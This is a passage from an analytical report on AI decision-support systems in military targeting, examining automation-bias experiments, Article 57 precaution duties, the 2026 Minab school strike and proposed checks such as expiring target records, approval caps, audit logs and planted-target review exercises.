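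| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Video of the scene | No detectable effect |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Their memory of a brief image | Reversed most answers when the AI disagreed |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | Nothing, because the question was about values | About half changed, as with human advice |

A little probability shows why this matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A person alone is right with probability p, an adviser is right with probability r, and their mistakes are independent. If the two disagree, the chance that the person is right is

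P(person right | disagreement) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

When a person and an adviser disagree about which of two options is correct, the person is more likely than not to be right only if they are more accurate than the adviser, so they should defer only to a more accurate adviser. Someone who is right 72% of the time, like Holbrook's laboratory group, should ignore an adviser that answers at random, because their chance of being right is still 72% when it disagrees with them. But if they believe the adviser is right 80% of the time, their own chance appears to be only 39%, and switching seems sensible.

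Holbrook's online participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were, at 3.78 on a five-point scale against 2.85 for themselves. Given that belief, deferring to the robot was logical. Their mistake was the belief itself, because they had no reason to trust the machine. The West Point cadets had much less reason to switch than the civilians in the same task, because the cadets were good at identifying aircraft and could see the picture, while the civilians had been close to guessing.

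The Israeli result fits this pattern less neatly, since the participants depended on intelligence from someone else and still resisted the AI. One difference is that they were approving an attack, so they could always be cautious and refuse. Holbrook's participants had to decide between enemies and civilians and could not wait. The Israeli participants may also have known more about how such systems fail.

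Military training could also explain some of the contrast. Nobody has given Holbrook's memory task to soldiers or the Israeli targeting task to civilians, so the effects of training and task can't be separated. At most, the results show that soldiers don't defer to AI automatically and are probably more likely to defer when they are unsure and can't check its advice.

### What the experiments leave out

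The reviewer at Minab probably faced a problem that none of these experiments reproduces. The formula above applies when a person and an adviser disagree. If both rely on the same false record, they agree, and the reviewer has no reason to hesitate.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether human approval catches misread context. They could give analysts a target file with an outdated label, have the AI repeat the label, and provide a recent image that takes two minutes to open. They could then measure how many analysts opened the image, and whether more did so when they thought the recommendation came from software.

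The experiments were also short. Participants made 10 or 12 decisions about targets in the aircraft, video and memory tasks, whereas an officer deciding on 80 targets an hour would make 640 in an eight-hour shift. In the West Point and Holbrook experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than any army would tolerate. If 2% of recommendations were wrong, the officer would see about 13 errors in a shift. People might be much worse at noticing mistakes after several hours in which the system had almost always been right. They might also get better with practice, but a 12-minute survey with ten rounds is too short to show which.

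Research is also lacking on how soldiers respond when an alert is missing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't detect omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. In the rounds without advice, participants gave only one answer, so the experiment couldn't measure whether they had been waiting for a warning. To test this, researchers would need a system that usually flags schools and hospitals and then fails to flag one.

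Finally, nobody in these studies had a commander asking for more targets. Participants could refuse a strike without consequences, and they didn't have to explain the refusal to a superior or find another target. Kahn and colleagues point out that personnel could be following standing procedures when they trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, in which case the fault would lie with senior officers rather than with the operator's bias. They suggest studying this with teams. Such an experiment could give some teams a target quota and others none, and count how many wrong targets each approved. If the quota made a large difference, training individual reviewers to be sceptical would leave much of the problem in place.

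## Legal duties of the person who approves, 2023–2026

Unlike a volunteer in an experiment, an officer who approves the wrong target in a war may break the law, even if the software made the mistake and the officer honestly believed its recommendation. Under international humanitarian law, the duties of whoever plans or decides on an attack include finding out facts that are missing from the file.

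### What the law requires before an attack

The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, describes these rules as binding custom. The people who plan or approve an attack have three main duties:

- **Verification:** they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.
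- **Precaution:** they must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, for example by using a smaller bomb or striking an office at night.
- **Proportionality:** they must refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The third duty depends heavily on the first. If a planner believes that a building is an empty naval store, they expect no civilian deaths, so even a small military advantage seems to justify the strike. The reasoning is sound, but it does not protect the people inside if the building is a school. Just Security accepts that a targeting officer at Minab could have passed the proportionality test in this way.

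The law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. An honest belief is not enough if no reasonable commander would have held it. What counts as "excessive" is largely a matter of judgment, because no formula sets how many lives a destroyed radar is worth. Verification leaves less room for judgment, since an investigator can usually establish whether anyone looked at a recent image.

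If planners are unsure whether a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, is serving a military purpose, the treaty also requires them to presume that it isn't. This helps only if they know the place is a school or have some reason to wonder, which a file listing it only as a "naval building" would not give them.

### What is feasible when the attacker sets the pace

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The crew of the Vincennes had a few minutes at most, in which little more was feasible than reading an altitude off a console. According to Just Security, time and resources count, but years-old data is hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible" when the target was a fixed site that the United States could readily observe.

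The law's requirements are less clear when attackers are short of time because of their own plan. A commander with 1,000 targets on the first day could argue that checking each one for half an hour was not feasible. If the law accepted this, an army could weaken its duty to verify by making its target list longer. It makes more sense to ask what was feasible for each attack, including whether the commander could have postponed it.

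Postponement can be a real military disadvantage, and reasonable commanders could disagree about how much surprise is worth. But in the Minab case, the planners had weeks before the war to look at a new satellite image, and could have done so without losing any surprise.

### Why recommending systems draw less regulation

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls the UN weapons talks the foremost international forum on the subject. Drafts that negotiators discussed there in 2025 covered weapons that can select and engage a target without a person intervening in those tasks, so they left out software whose user approves each strike.

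The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has a similar limit. The version issued in January 2023 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It applies only to weapons, including some that suggest targets to an operator, so it seems not to cover Maven, which is not itself a weapon.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a US-led statement that dozens of states have endorsed, covers military AI broadly, including decision-support systems. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and training gives an approver little help when the record they rely on is outdated.

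The gap exists because much of the debate concerned machines killing without a human decision, and a recommendation-only arrangement appears to solve that problem. The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, reports research suggesting that decision-support software is likely to face less scrutiny and far fewer obstacles to deployment than autonomous weapons. Liu (2024), in *The Case for AI-Based Decision Support Systems Oversight*, criticises the lack of regulatory oversight and the ambiguity of the law. SIPRI points out that decision-support systems also raise issues that the talks on autonomous weapons have barely explored, so extending the same rules to these systems would not be enough.

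Article 57 applies to an attack even if the software behind it is less regulated, and whether the information came from an algorithm, a satellite analyst or an informant. But its duties arise when somebody plans an attack, while rules on weapons can require testing years earlier, before anyone has a target in mind.

### Does a recommendation change anything in law?

One view is that a tool that only recommends leaves everyone's legal duties as they were, and that software can't take over a person's responsibility. On this view, a commander who bombs a school on a computer's advice is in the same legal position as one who does so on a spy's advice.

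This correctly identifies who is responsible, but not what that person has to do. A commander who relies on a spy is expected to know something about the spy's record, and an article on the German blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that the same applies to software. If an army uses AI in targeting, its duty to verify must include precautions to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable. The officer approving a strike can't test the system at the console, so most of this work falls to the people who buy, test and maintain it.

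Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" to illustrate how the duty could apply at three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. In the Gaza example, these correspond roughly to deciding which kinds of people the army may attack, whether a particular man is one of them, and whether he is in the house. Somebody else has usually settled the first question before an officer sees a name. If that person wrongly counted rescue workers as militants, the officer could confirm a rescue worker's job, face and address and still approve an attack on a civilian.

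### Dorsey and Bo on the duty of precaution

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that these systems can do harm even though they only assist people. Using reports about the IDF, they argue that software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets, which can limit or exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. They are particularly concerned that cognitive bias, system error and speed threaten compliance with the duty of precaution.

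When an officer receives a file with a man's name, an address and an estimate of five civilian deaths, the only question left may seem to be whether five is too many. The officer may never ask whether the man is a fighter, or whether striking him on the road would endanger fewer people. The record would then show that a human made the decision, even though nobody may have made the checks that Article 57 requires.

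Software that only recommends can still influence a legal judgment. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl describes how a system that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave might flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data. If the officer shares the assumptions built into the software about what a threat looks like, nobody is likely to notice the mistake. Greipl also argues that the law is built around an unusually rational decision-maker who stays in control of the technology, which makes human approval look more dependable than it is.

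Shereshevsky and two colleagues found no evidence of automation bias in an experiment with Israeli personnel, which weakens the part of Dorsey and Bo's case that rests on cognitive bias. It weakens the part about speed much less, because an officer who distrusts the software but has 20 seconds still can't verify anything. However, Dorsey and Bo's case study depends on reports that the IDF disputes, and long before AI, officers were already approving files that other people had compiled. Software probably didn't create this weakness in the duty of precaution, but it allows an army to repeat it far more often.

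### Could better information improve compliance?

Supporters think these systems could help armies obey the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports the argument that faster and wider analysis can make compliance easier and reduce the risk to civilians. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* says that, until data show otherwise, nobody can rule out that AI will help commanders cover more sources in real time. Greipl also sees potential benefits, many in decisions far from the battlefield, and mentions research on systems that help people manage their emotions.

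These supporters have a good point, but it implies that better tools should raise the standard of verification, which armies may not welcome. If software can compare ten years of satellite images in a few seconds, the comparison becomes feasible. An army that has the software will then find it harder to justify skipping the comparison, and if it praises the software's speed, it can't reasonably say that it had no time to search for a school.

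Commanders with access to information may still fail to comply, because they may use the time saved to make a longer list of targets. The law doesn't forbid a longer list as long as each attack meets the three duties.

### More lawful targets and less restraint

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky think the longer target list is a danger even if every target on it is correct. Shereshevsky explains why in his article on military AI. The law permits armies to attack lawful targets but doesn't require them to. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and attack everything the law allowed, and the people who wrote the rules could count on some of this restraint. Software that finds targets quickly removes one of the practical limits.

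His example compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose that every target is genuine and that each strike kills one civilian, which no commander considers excessive. If the army attacks them all, about 18,250 civilians die instead of 100. The proportionality rule doesn't prevent this because it applies to each attack separately and sets no limit on the total for a war. A reviewer who catches every error wouldn't prevent it either, since the target list contains no errors.

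The two authors suggest a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use these systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that the rule could encourage defenders to hide among civilians. Militaries could also come to treat a threshold as an allowance, as apparently happened with the IDF's reported limits in Gaza.

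Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. A state determined to destroy as much as possible might do so without AI, as far as its staffing allowed, and faster targeting might shorten a war. Gaza gives the theory some support, because the air force reportedly ran out of targets of military value in earlier wars, but Israeli commanders also loosened their rules in 2023. The IDF hasn't released the evidence needed to separate the effect of the software from that of the rules.

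Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, also make a moral case against fully autonomous weapons, which applies even if such weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. A system that only recommends at least leaves someone able to spare a target that the law would allow them to attack. How often anyone does so probably depends on how many targets are waiting and what commanders expect.

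### Minab as a mistake of fact or a failure to check

A mistake of fact and a failure to check can have the same result, but the law treats them differently. Suppose a planner studies a barracks in the afternoon, sees only soldiers, and approves a strike for that night. A family takes shelter there after dark, and nobody could reasonably have known. This is a mistake of fact, and the planner has probably met the duty to verify. If the planner had instead relied on a ten-year-old file and never looked at the site, they would have failed in that duty, even if they believed just as sincerely that only soldiers were there.

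Minab looks much more like the second case. The building had been a school for about ten years, and the change was visible from above. Just Security identifies two possible violations in the strike. The first is hitting a civilian building, which US doctrine excuses if the attackers reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful, so the outcome depends on whether their belief was reasonable. The second is failing to take reasonable steps to verify the building's current use, which would be a violation in itself.

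Human rights groups reached similar conclusions. Human Rights Watch said the investigation's reported findings showed a violation that was more than "a blameless mistake". Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound, and concluded that US forces had failed to take feasible precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cautions that whether a targeting error breaks the law depends on the circumstances, which it calls "telling" in this case.

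The introduction to Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, includes the question of why Iran would put a school next to a military facility. The question is fair because defenders also have a duty to protect their civilians from attack. But a defender's failure to do so doesn't release the attacker from verifying its targets, and a school beside a base is a reason to check the boundary between them more carefully.

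Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target before the second and third missiles. If the surviving teacher's timing is right, less than a minute passed between the first two impacts. That would have left almost no time to see children and stop the next missile, so any failure probably occurred during planning.

The approval process included a legal check, but it probably could not have helped. A military lawyer is supposed to confirm at each level of command that targets are lawful. But according to Just Security, a lawyer who reviewed the outdated classification would not have discovered the error. Just Security therefore describes the failure as systemic, with responsibility shared by the targeting officers, the lawyers and the commander.

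### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

Breaking the law of war is not always a war crime. A March article in Just Security considered a war crimes case unlikely to succeed because the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. It described a court-martial for dereliction of duty as more realistic, since prosecutors would need to prove only that a service member knew or should have known of a duty and culpably neglected it. An article in Lawfare, a US legal site, was more open to a war crimes charge if individuals had acted recklessly enough, and argued that investigators should also consider the cuts to civilian-harm staff.

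In September 2026 the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts appointed through the UN Human Rights Council, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) quotes the central passage. The mission noted that the United States had not answered its requests for information or fully disclosed its own investigation.

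The UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It described the school as clearly identifiable, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), and found no evidence of military use. In its view, US forces were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, as quoted in Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). It did not accuse the United States of knowingly attacking a school.

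According to Ynet, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not verified it well enough. This differs from earlier press accounts, in which the preliminary US inquiry blamed an old database label. The two explanations could both be true if planners hoped to hit a commander at the base and took their list of its buildings from the old record. A commander who might leave would also have given them more reason to hurry than a naval building would. But they could have checked what the building was used for long before anyone reported that he was there.

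Even people who don't defend the strike have criticized the finding. The Opinio Juris critic calls the US and Israeli attack on Iran an act of aggression and has no doubt that both countries committed war crimes during the conflict, but finds this part of the mission's analysis unconvincing. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The category of crime is awkward because an indiscriminate attack is typically one that isn't aimed at a specific military target, whereas these missiles were aimed precisely at one building. The mission's conclusion makes more sense if an attacker who hasn't checked what a building is can't be said to have aimed at a military target.

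The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding. The objections Gulf News quotes are about the Human Rights Council and Iran's own conduct, and include no account of what anyone did to verify the target.

The finding that US forces failed to verify the target is well supported. Recklessness is less certain because it depends on what particular people knew. In March, Just Security doubted that there was recklessness, on the assumption that nobody had specifically warned commanders about the misclassification. CNN reported in July that commanders had bypassed warnings about old data. That makes recklessness more plausible, though less so if the warnings covered Iranian records in general. The unpublished US investigation could show what the commanders saw.

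The failure to verify would be a violation whether or not Maven had any part in the strike. If Maven carried the old label into the target list, the people who deployed it would also be responsible under the argument on Völkerrechtsblog. Investigators would then need to ask whether anyone had tested how the system handled a ten-year-old record, and whether it showed the record's age to the person approving the strike.

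## Checks that could catch a misread context

The officer who approves a strike usually can't survey the site or test the software, so much depends on checks that other people have built into the process. By late 2026, some were in use and bills in Congress would require others. A few are only ideas that follow from what went wrong at Minab. Hardly any have published test results.

| Check | Error it can catch | Main cost | Evidence |
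|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date on target records | A building whose use has changed | Analysts' time, mostly before a war | The Minab case |
| Link between analysts' notes and the target database | A mistake that somebody has already noticed | Software work, and staff to settle each doubt | The Minab case |
| Current imagery and other outside data | Changed use, and civilians missing from the record | Collecting the data and looking at it | Available, but with no published catch rate |
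| Judging the evidence before seeing the recommendation | Quick agreement with wrong advice | An extra step for every target | Experiments, not encouraging |
| Limit on approvals per reviewer | Errors that a person with more time would see | More reviewers or fewer strikes | Indirect |
| Training | Recognition errors and misuse of the software | Time away from other work | Some, from other tasks |
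| Assessment after the strike | The same error next time | Analysts, and possibly a pause | Cases where nobody did it |

### Records that expire

Under an expiry rule, the target database would withhold from planners any entry last verified more than, say, a year ago until an analyst had checked the site again. If buildings changed use at random times and the yearly check always caught the change, a wrong label would last six months on average, compared with about ten years for the one at Minab.

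The yearly check won't always work. Analysts looked at the Minab site several times after 2019 without correcting the database, and a careless renewal would have given the old label a new date. An analyst who renews an entry should therefore have to record which image they used, its date and what the building is used for now.

The number of analysts needed depends mostly on when the work happens. Suppose a command keeps 10,000 fixed sites on file and each renewal takes half an hour. Renewing them all once a year takes 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time analysts. If the command leaves the renewals to the last week before a war, it needs 125 people.

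Congress doesn't seem to have taken up the idea of an age limit for target records. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews the Senate's military AI bills and both chambers' versions of the annual defence bill, and describes no provision that would set one.

### Warnings and blocks

The military's target databases reportedly warned about old Iranian data, and commanders bypassed the warnings. A warning lets the people who want a target decide whether to proceed, whereas a block would stop them until somebody supplied new evidence.

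Suppose 600 files carry a warning about their age, and 12 of them (2%) describe buildings that civilians now use. A commander who dismisses every warning is right 588 times and may never hear about the other 12, so experience teaches that the warnings don't matter. A block would make analysts check all 600. The work needed to find one wrong target is

hours per error found = t / (e × d)

where t is the time per check in hours, e is the share of files that are wrong, and d is the chance that the check detects a wrong one. With half an hour per check and a perfect check, the answer is 25 hours. If analysts recognise only half of the changed buildings, it is 50. That is three to six working days for one analyst, which seems cheap if the building might be a school.

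Blocks can also fail. The 2003 standby order for Patriot launchers was a block, and by Hawley's account an officer lifted it by mistake. The stricter block that followed might have let a ballistic missile through.

A sensible block would therefore be narrow. It could cover only fixed sites with expired records, exempt troops who are defending themselves, and let a named senior officer lift it by writing down the reason. That officer could still give in to pressure for more targets, but investigators could examine who lifted the block and why, and anyone could count how often blocks were lifted.

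### Doubts that reach the planner

Linking analysts' notes to the target database would catch mistakes that someone has already spotted, like the one an analyst recorded at Minab in 2019. An analyst would also have to resolve each doubt with dated evidence, which would probably take more work than building the software. Until then, marking the entry as disputed would be safer than leaving a hurried planner to decide which record is right.

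The Pentagon is already combining its data, but its aim is speed. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that analysts using the old workflow turned between eight disconnected screens. He called the Pentagon's War Data Platform a "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. A single source that included the 2019 note would have made it more widely available, but one that included only the official label would have shown the school as a naval building on every screen.

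### A second look from outside the file

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, which requires the operator to search outside data for places such as schools, hospitals and housing around a proposed target. The search always includes the no-strike list, and the customer chooses the radius, the other datasets and the number of searches. Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding phone locations, recent photos from social media or material from aid groups. An optional AI tool looks for signs of civilians in such material, and the operator confirms or rejects what it finds.

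At Minab, a search of the no-strike list alone would have found the school only if someone had added it. A search of a public map might have shown a school next to the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the school less than 100 yards from the naval installation. The operator would then have had to notice that the school was the target itself, rather than a nearby building to protect from the blast. A recent image marked with the target's coordinates would make that hard to miss.

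Searching a wider area around a target isn't always better, because the number of results grows with the square of the radius. In a town with ten recorded schools, clinics and similar places per square kilometre, a 500-metre search returns about eight of them, and a one-kilometre search returns about 31. Few people will read 31 results carefully for every target.

New data can be added quickly. Stanley said that Maven's teams had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. But someone has to request the data, and Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who thinks US troops misread the van at Barisha, argued in Newsweek on 26 November 2026 that false assumptions go unchallenged and that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians.

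AI Magazine (2021) reports that civilian casualties fell after the US military began acting on Lewis's recommendations, and that he drafted an executive order on the subject, which President Obama signed. Palantir's check only partly answers his complaint, because a customer can choose a small radius and an old list and find almost nothing.

ARI, a US policy group, wants Congress to make suppliers document an AI system's known failure modes before they win a contract. This could expose a system that treats a ten-year-old record like a new one, but only if somebody tests for it.

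### Judging the evidence first

A reviewer could also study the evidence and write down a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation. This might keep the recommendation from influencing what the reviewer looks for.

Experiments give less support than one might expect for having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Participants in Holbrook's and Tossell's studies did this, and many still changed their answers after receiving advice. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, and such a group might have done even worse.

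The reviewer's initial judgment, written before seeing the software's recommendation, is still useful as a record. If the reviewer can't erase it, a colleague can ask about every case in which the software changed the reviewer's mind. Writing these judgments for 1,000 targets takes about 83 hours at five minutes each, and that time is wasted if the only evidence is an outdated file.

### Fewer approvals and better training

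Jan Egeland, head of the Norwegian Refugee Council, warns in the foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026) that AI can propose targets faster than people can validate them. A cap on approvals per person would force a command to add reviewers or slow down.

The number of reviewers needed looks manageable. Just Security quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that US forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, an average of 500 a day. If each reviewer could approve at most 20 targets a day, leaving 24 minutes for each in an eight-hour shift, the campaign would have needed an average of 25 reviewers a day. The first day would have needed about 50, but planners had weeks to prepare for it.

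Nobody appears to have compared capped reviewers with uncapped ones. The cap should help with errors visible in the material, such as an intelligence report that contradicts the summary above it, but it would not by itself have saved the school at Minab.

ARI has also proposed a minimum decision time of five seconds before an autonomous weapon engages. Commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to urgent defence. The delay might prevent a reflexive decision with these weapons, but it would achieve nothing as a rule for reviewing target files, since even the hurried reviews that one Israeli officer described took 20 seconds.

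Training is the most popular remedy in Congress. The Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to train personnel to question, override or disengage military AI. CSET recommends formal examinations for operators in lethal operations and repeated certification of whole units. Current training falls well short of these proposals. *Military Implications in the Age of AI* (2025) observes that most instruction covers what AI can do for service members, and that the technology is advancing faster than the military can teach it. By Stanley's figures, the Pentagon's general AI platform has more than 1.2 million users and has trained more than 30,000 people, a number equal to about 2.5% of its users, though most of those users have no role in targeting.

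There is some evidence that training helps, but it is thin. Intelligence analysts got better at spotting AI-generated images after a course. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, though their training may not be the reason. Telling officers to be sceptical of AI will probably do little to help them notice outdated records. Teaching them to find the date of the newest image before reading anything else might help more. Just Security criticises the bills for not describing what effective training should contain.

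### The September hearing and the bills

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives heard five witnesses on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists them.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that faster targeting makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment.

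Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He also called for specialised training for people who work on targeting.

An audit needs a good log. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI. According to Just Security, the bills give little guidance on what such records must contain. To help catch a misread context, the log should at least show which images the reviewer opened, how old they were, and how long the reviewer spent on them. Such a log would also partly answer Klasing.

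The House version of the defence bill would extend the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive to systems that recommend or materially influence decisions about force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". The bill would bring software like Maven under rules on testing, auditing and human intervention. But according to Just Security, none of the legislation deals with the pace of operations.

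### Assessment after the strike

Assessing a strike after it happens can prevent the same kind of mistake in later strikes. Within a week of the Minab strike, early assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school. At the pace reported then, US forces would have struck roughly 3,400 targets by that point, leaving about 9,600 of the 13,000 that Stanley counts. Commanders could have taken every fixed site with an equally old record off the target list until it had been checked.

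Hudson (2026) points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Pausing a whole campaign would give the enemy time to recover, and commanders would resist it. Pausing only strikes on targets that share the suspected fault would disrupt operations much less, but investigators would have to identify the fault quickly.

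The Senate's defence bill would create a repository of military AI failures, but the repository could miss a case like Minab. If Maven correctly displayed an old label, an engineer could reasonably say that the software had worked, and nobody would file a report. Assessments should also record which software contributed to each strike. Shabibi could not tell whether Maven had changed the toll in Somalia, partly because the Pentagon has not disclosed this information.

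### The military case against slower approval

Slow approval can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at first the head of Central Command had to approve every bomb. US forces passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of restrictive rules. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days.

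Stanley credits Maven and the Pentagon's data platform with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds" in Iran, and says coordinating targets there now takes hours instead of weeks. His statement gives no figure for wrong targets.

Deptula's examples are persuasive about moving targets and rules that demand too much. Some of the delays in Syria arose because commanders wanted to be completely certain that no civilian would be harmed. An expiry date demands much less, and if a building has stood in one place for years, analysts can do the work before the war starts. Deptula also argues that tools for checking on civilians wouldn't apply in a war with China, which would involve thousands of targets a day, such as an invasion fleet or a commander in a deep bunker. His argument is fair for ships at sea but less convincing for infrastructure in cities, and an anonymous Pentagon official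 told the same magazine that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk.

Waiting sometimes does very little harm. In 2010, Houston Cantwell, now a retired Air Force general, was flying over an Army convoy in Afghanistan when the convoy came under fire from buildings in a town. He and his wingman could lawfully have bombed the buildings but held back because they were worried about harming civilians. The fire didn't seem to be doing much damage, and a gunship better suited to the job arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

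### Planting false targets to measure review

An army could find out which of these checks work by planting false targets in an exercise and counting how many its reviewers stop. Suppose it plants 200 and the reviewers stop 150. The catch rate is 75%, and the usual 95% interval is

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.75 ± 0.06

or about 69% to 81%. A commander might be satisfied with that until somebody splits the invented results by kind of error.

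| Planted error | Planted | Stopped | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as a van labelled as a missile launcher | 150 | 140 | 93% | 89% to 97% |
| Outdated use, such as a school listed as a naval store | 50 | 10 | 20% | 9% to 31% |
| All | 200 | 150 | 75% | 69% to 81% |

The reviewers catch 93% of obvious errors but only 20% of those caused by outdated records. The 75% figure therefore depends on the mix of errors that the exercise's designers chose. If 80% of the wrong targets in a real war came from outdated records, the same reviewers would stop only about 35% of them (0.2 × 93% + 0.8 × 20%).

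Software tests can miss the same weakness. Just Security cites early trials in which Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow. Those figures measure only object recognition. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the Pentagon waive its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained people, but a system could meet that standard on average and still misjudge every converted building. Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closer to what is needed because it would require testing with a realistic civilian presence.

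The exercise should also include many sound targets, because otherwise reviewers could stop all 200 false ones by rejecting everything. It should run on a separate copy of the system so that no planted target can reach a real strike list. It also needs more than 50 outdated records, because halving the width of that interval takes about 200.

The army could then repeat the exercise with one check added at a time. If reviewers who see a recent image marked with its date stop 40 of the 50 outdated targets instead of 10, the image is probably worth providing. If reviewers still stop only 10 after a week of training, the analysts would do better to spend that week updating records.
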